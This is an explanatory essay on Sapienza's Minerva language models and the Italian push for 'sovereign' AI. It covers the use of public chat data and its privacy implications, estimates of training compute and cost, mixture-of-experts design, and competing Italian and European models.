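Babelscape says that users' conversations with Minerva 7B, collected while it was open to the public, significantly improved ChatMinerva's conversational abilities and the quality of its answers. Navigli said that "every prompt, interaction, and piece of feedback" had helped.

Developers can learn from such conversations what people want from an Italian assistant. They can also pair users' requests with better answers, written by people or by a stronger model, to make new training examples. If users rate the answers, developers can train the model to prefer the kind that users liked. Babelscape does not say which of these methods the team used, how many conversations it collected or how it removed personal information.

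The team had good reason to want this material because much of Minerva 7B's instruction data was in English or translated from it, whereas these requests came from people who had chosen to try an Italian chatbot. Davide and Collovà suspect that English-centred preference data, which teaches a model which answers people prefer, contributed to Minerva 7B's tendency to accept false assumptions. Feedback from Italian users might help to correct that. However, ChatGPT almost certainly has far more Italian users than Minerva, so this feedback does not give the team an advantage over the large companies.

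In 2024, Sapienza University of Rome told users little about how their chats would be used. When it opened Minerva 7B to the public, it said that the test phase would allow "further refinement based on discussions in the coming days". The "discussions" could have meant users' chats with the model, but could equally have meant public debate about it. Sapienza NLP's *Announcing Minerva-7B* invited people to try the model and warned that it could produce incorrect or biased answers, but did not mention keeping conversations or training on them. Navigli was clearer in London in September 2025, when he told his audience that their prompts would make Minerva grow, but by then the chatbot had been open for ten months.

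What the chat site told people before they typed matters most, since a press release is not a privacy notice. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and EU data protection law requires organisations to explain what they will use personal data for. The conversations also make the new model harder for outsiders to check, because the team could not publish them in full without exposing the people who wrote them.

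Babelscape's commercial plans make a clear explanation more important. People who tried Minerva 7B in 2024 were helping a publicly funded university project. They might have been less willing to help train a product that a private company would offer to hospitals and the defence sector.

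## The 20-billion-parameter model of November 2026 and the question of scale

In June 2026 Navigli promised a version of Minerva with 20 billion parameters for the autumn. The news agency Adnkronos reported on it on 25 November. Pulcini (2026), in *MinarvaE*, describes a Sapienza model of that size that reasons step by step, uses a mixture-of-experts design and is meant to be both competitive and attentive to Italian culture. The name in the title looks like a misprint, since all the earlier models are called Minerva. The headline also quotes "we must not yield to the US and China" without naming a speaker, though the words are close to Navigli's view.

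As of early December, Sapienza does not appear to have released the model for download or published its training data or test scores, so it is too early to say whether Minerva has caught up with foreign models of its size. But the new model's design does make it differ from Minerva 7B in how much it costs to run and where it can run.

### More parameters, but perhaps less computation

Minerva 7B is a dense model, so it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of the network's large blocks with sets of smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. It then combines their results and passes them to the next layer, where another router chooses again. Despite the name, the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.

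The cost of each token therefore depends mostly on the active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Sapienza's figure isn't known, but a similar Italian model gives an idea. EngGPT2, from the IT company Engineering, has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. If the new Minerva used the same share, it would have

20 × 3/16 = 3.75 billion

active parameters, about half as many as Minerva 7B. The larger model could then be cheaper to run per token than the smaller one.

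The computer still has to hold all 20 billion parameters in memory, because the model may need any of its experts for the next token. That takes 40 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for Minerva 7B. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 10 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. The compressed model would fit on a good laptop but not on most phones, and Navigli wants models that run offline on small devices.

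A reasoning model needs still more computation because it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers typically train one by giving it problems with known solutions, letting it make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that end correctly. On the brick riddle that ChatMinerva failed, such a model might try 1.5 kilos, find that the equation doesn't balance and start again. If it writes ten times as many tokens, the answer takes about ten times as much computation, so a design with few active parameters makes sense.

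In November 2025, Navigli listed fragile reasoning among the limits of current language models. A year later, his group adopted a technique that OpenAI had been selling since September 2024.

### What "millions, not billions" can buy

Navigli argues that public research should create know-how, attract talent and work with industry, and that this costs "millions, not billions". That estimate can be checked against Minerva 7B.

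Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) produce the prediction, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameter. Sapienza NLP gives 2.48 trillion training tokens for Minerva 7B, so the total is

6 × 7 billion × 2.48 trillion ≈ 1.04 × 10²³ operations.

An Nvidia A100, the type of processor in Leonardo, can do roughly 300 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the run needs about 241,000 processor-hours, or eleven weeks on 128 processors. That roughly fits the several weeks the group reported for its largest model. At an assumed rental price of €2 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about €480,000.

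Failed runs, experiments, data preparation and salaries cost extra. If each member earned €50,000, the team of 20 that Navigli mentions would cost €1 million a year. The whole project still costs millions, as he said, although that total excludes most of what the public spent to build Leonardo.

The same formula shows how Minerva compares with other models. The token counts for Llama 3 and Qwen3 come from Scoleri, Mone and colleagues (2026), who built EngGPT2. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

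| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Operations | Relative to Minerva 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 × 10²² | 0.4 |
| Minerva 7B | 7 | 2.48 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 36 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 350 |
| Grok 4 | not disclosed | not disclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 4,800 |

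Navigli prefers to compare Minerva with foreign models "of equal size", but those models have had far more training. Llama 3.1 8B had seven times as much, which may explain part of its lead in Italian. Seven times €480,000 is only €3.4 million, so a budget in the millions could pay for a small model with as much training as Meta's, if the team could find enough good text.

Navigli's figure is right for the efficient models he described in the newspaper, but too low for the "frontier AI technology" he spoke of when Babelscape launched ChatMinerva. At the same price per operation, Grok 4 would have cost more than €2 billion. Newer chips do more work per euro, so the real bill was probably lower, but it was still far beyond a university's means. The frontier models of late 2026 have probably used more computation than Grok 4.

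### Falling prices help the competition too

The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen steeply for several years. Training has also become cheaper, for some of the same reasons. Better training data and designs such as MoE let developers achieve the same ability with a smaller network, and small teams can copy much of this once others publish it. EngGPT2 is an example. Scoleri and colleagues report that it performs about as well as dense models with 8 to 16 billion parameters on several standard tests, while needing between a fifth and half of the computing power to run. Those tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming, so they provide little evidence of how well the model handles Italian.

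But foreign models get cheaper as well. If the price of an answer fell from 30 cents to a tenth of a cent, a ministry that needed answers to a million difficult questions would pay €1,000 instead of €300,000. It would then have no financial reason to pay for a national model. It might still want one for control, but a downloaded foreign model offers much of that too.

Lost in the Middle's *L'AI italiana sovranista è un disastro*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, gives the example of GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai had released it under a licence that lets anyone download and keep it. Independent tests put it close to the best closed American models, and it runs on Chinese chips. An Italian organisation with enough hardware could run it without permission from Washington or Beijing.

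It would still get a model whose Chinese developer had chosen the training text, so Navigli's point about culture and viewpoint has some merit. But further training on Italian text can change some of what the model learned, and it costs much less than training a new model from scratch.

The newsletter also describes an Italian project that comes close to Navigli's offline ideal without pretraining a model. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, wrote DwarfStar, software that runs the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash on a personal computer. It is not yet for everyone, because it needs a Mac with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory, or a comparable machine. Sanfilippo wrote it because he considers AI "too critical to be just a provided service", a view close to Navigli's.

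### Emma and the word "sovereign"

The newsletter's main target was Emma, a 550-million-parameter chatbot that the Italian company Egomnia launched in June 2026. Its promoter, Matteo Achilli, spoke of critical infrastructure and "redemption" from American domination. When someone asked how much the seven dwarfs weighed, Emma replied that they were about four billion years old. Egomnia withdrew the chatbot within a week.

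Lost in the Middle argues that a country with technological sovereignty doesn't need to proclaim it. Z.ai never used the word, but it released a model that the United States couldn't switch off. Emma was called sovereign but had little else to offer. On this view, the label "sovereign" invites people to judge a product by its nationality instead of its quality, and each failure makes the next Italian project harder to take seriously.

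The newsletter doesn't mention Minerva, and comparing it with Emma would be unfair in important ways. Navigli's group was fairly open about how it made Minerva, and Sapienza NLP warned users not to expect a ChatGPT. The group also built its models before making large claims about them. Yet GLM-5.2 has 37 times as many parameters as the new 20-billion model, and by using the word "frontier" Navigli also promised more than the product delivered, though the gap was much smaller than Emma's.

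### Too many small teams?

Another objection is that Italy spreads too little money over too many models. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues compared EngGPT2 with four other Italian models: Minerva 7B, Velvet-14B, FastwebMIIA-7B and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B. LLaMAntino is an adaptation of Llama, but the other teams each paid for their own pretraining. They also had to solve many of the same problems, such as how to clean Italian web text.

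The overlap has grown since then. When Engineering presented EngGPT2 in March 2026, it was an MoE model, trained from scratch and able to reason step by step. Sapienza's November model has the same three features and is only slightly larger. But about a quarter of EngGPT2's training data is Italian, compared with nearly half of Minerva 7B's. A critic could still reasonably ask why Italy needed models from both Engineering and Sapienza.

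Merging the teams would help less than it seems. If each of the four teams that pretrained a model had as much computing as was used for Minerva 7B, together they could train one model with four times that amount, which is still less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. They would probably gain more by sharing cleaned text, example conversations and tests while continuing to try different designs.

According to Longo, the companies have also chosen different markets. Almawave, a listed company, develops Velvet for European languages and for regulated sectors such as public administration and finance. Domyn, formerly iGenius, sells to similar customers but builds much larger models, including one with about 260 billion parameters. Asc27 makes a family of specialised models called Vitruvian. Longo thinks naming a national champion is impossible and perhaps unfair.

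Fabio Momola of Engineering told a Corriere della Sera event that specialised models are the route for Italy and Europe, according to Zazoom's *Ia Momola Engineering* (2026). His company has a competing model to promote, but a model that only has to summarise medical reports does need less general knowledge than a public chatbot, so a small budget achieves more. Navigli also wants Minerva used in hospitals and public offices, though he has put much of his public effort into a general assistant.

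### The industrial gap

Even a single, well-funded Italian model might not answer the most serious criticism, that Europe is weak at turning research into applications. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ross, Minerva e la ricerca perduta della sovranità digitale europea* (2026) argues that Brussels's real challenge is building the industrial scale to turn research into globally competitive platforms, rather than writing new rules or just finding new funds. Ceci's *The EU seeks digital sovereignty* describes the same gap across the EU, and da Empoli also writes about Europe as a whole. Antonio Cisternino, however, was criticizing ChatMinerva itself when he complained that 7 billion parameters are very few.

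The more users a model has, the sooner running it takes more computation than training it did. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Training Minerva 7B therefore took as much computation as processing about 7.4 trillion tokens in use. If each user accounted for 5,000 tokens a day, including any web pages the model reads, a million users would reach that total in four years and a hundred million would reach it in 15 days.

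A university can borrow a supercomputer for a few weeks of training, but a popular chatbot needs computers every day, and staff to maintain and sell the service. Astrid's *Digital sovereignty* puts the cost of matching American cloud and AI companies at no less than €500 billion over a decade. That figure includes data centres and software far beyond a language model, so it doesn't contradict Navigli's "millions", but it does mean that his millions would buy only a small part of the independence he wants.

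Navigli proposes working with companies and keeping the models small enough for customers to run on their own machines, so that Sapienza would not have to serve millions of people itself. Under a proposal in Eunews, public bodies would favour European technology in their purchasing, an open European model would serve as a platform for other companies' products, and small firms would get light models that run on modest equipment. This plan is more plausible than imitating OpenAI, but it works only if customers prefer the Italian model to a free foreign one of the same size.

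### European alternatives

The European Commission has meanwhile backed a much larger model. It chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn with the German research organisation Fraunhofer, as the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The consortium plans to use public supercomputers to train an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised the model within a year. He argues that Europe already has enough computing power, since training a frontier model takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of users. Lost in the Middle called the project a well-funded promise that is not yet a product.

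Zazoom's *IA la sfida europea dei supercomputer* (2026) reports that one of Europe's public supercomputers was used in November to test a model with almost a trillion parameters, although testing a model may require far less computing than training it.

Europe also has an established private developer in Mistral. In October 2026 the French company presented Large 4, which Iasevoli, in *Large4*, calls a potential European competitor to American and Chinese models. Relying on a French supplier would remove much of the worry about an order from Washington, at no cost to Italian taxpayers, but foreigners would still decide how much Italian goes into the training text.

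A public alternative would be a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The Italian physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi supports the idea. Il Messaggero's *Schlein e il Nobel Parisi* reports that in June 2026 he joined Elly Schlein, the leader of Italy's Democratic Party, in calling for a European AI to contain Big Tech. A shared laboratory would end much of the duplication and could pay for training runs hundreds of times larger than Minerva's. Governments would have to agree on who controls the models and who profits from them, which is harder than agreeing on how to share discoveries about particles. The laboratory's researchers would also have to divide their attention among two dozen languages, including Italian.

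The planned EU gigafactories would let everyone share computers without having to build the same model. In 2025, the European Commission initially planned to raise €20 billion for up to five of these large computing centres. The Commission says a gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If those chips were only as fast as Leonardo's and all worked together as efficiently, one centre could repeat Minerva 7B's training in about two and a half hours. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 16 months, or a few months on current chips.

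Navigli did not mention EUROPA, Mistral, a CERN for AI or the gigafactories in his Corriere article or in his remarks at the ChatMinerva launch. He called there for a national ecosystem and for showing what "Europe and Italy" can build. Gigafactories would suit that approach best, since his group already depends on a public supercomputer and could keep its own model. With a single European laboratory, he would have to decide whether Italian researchers should control a small model or have a share in a large one.
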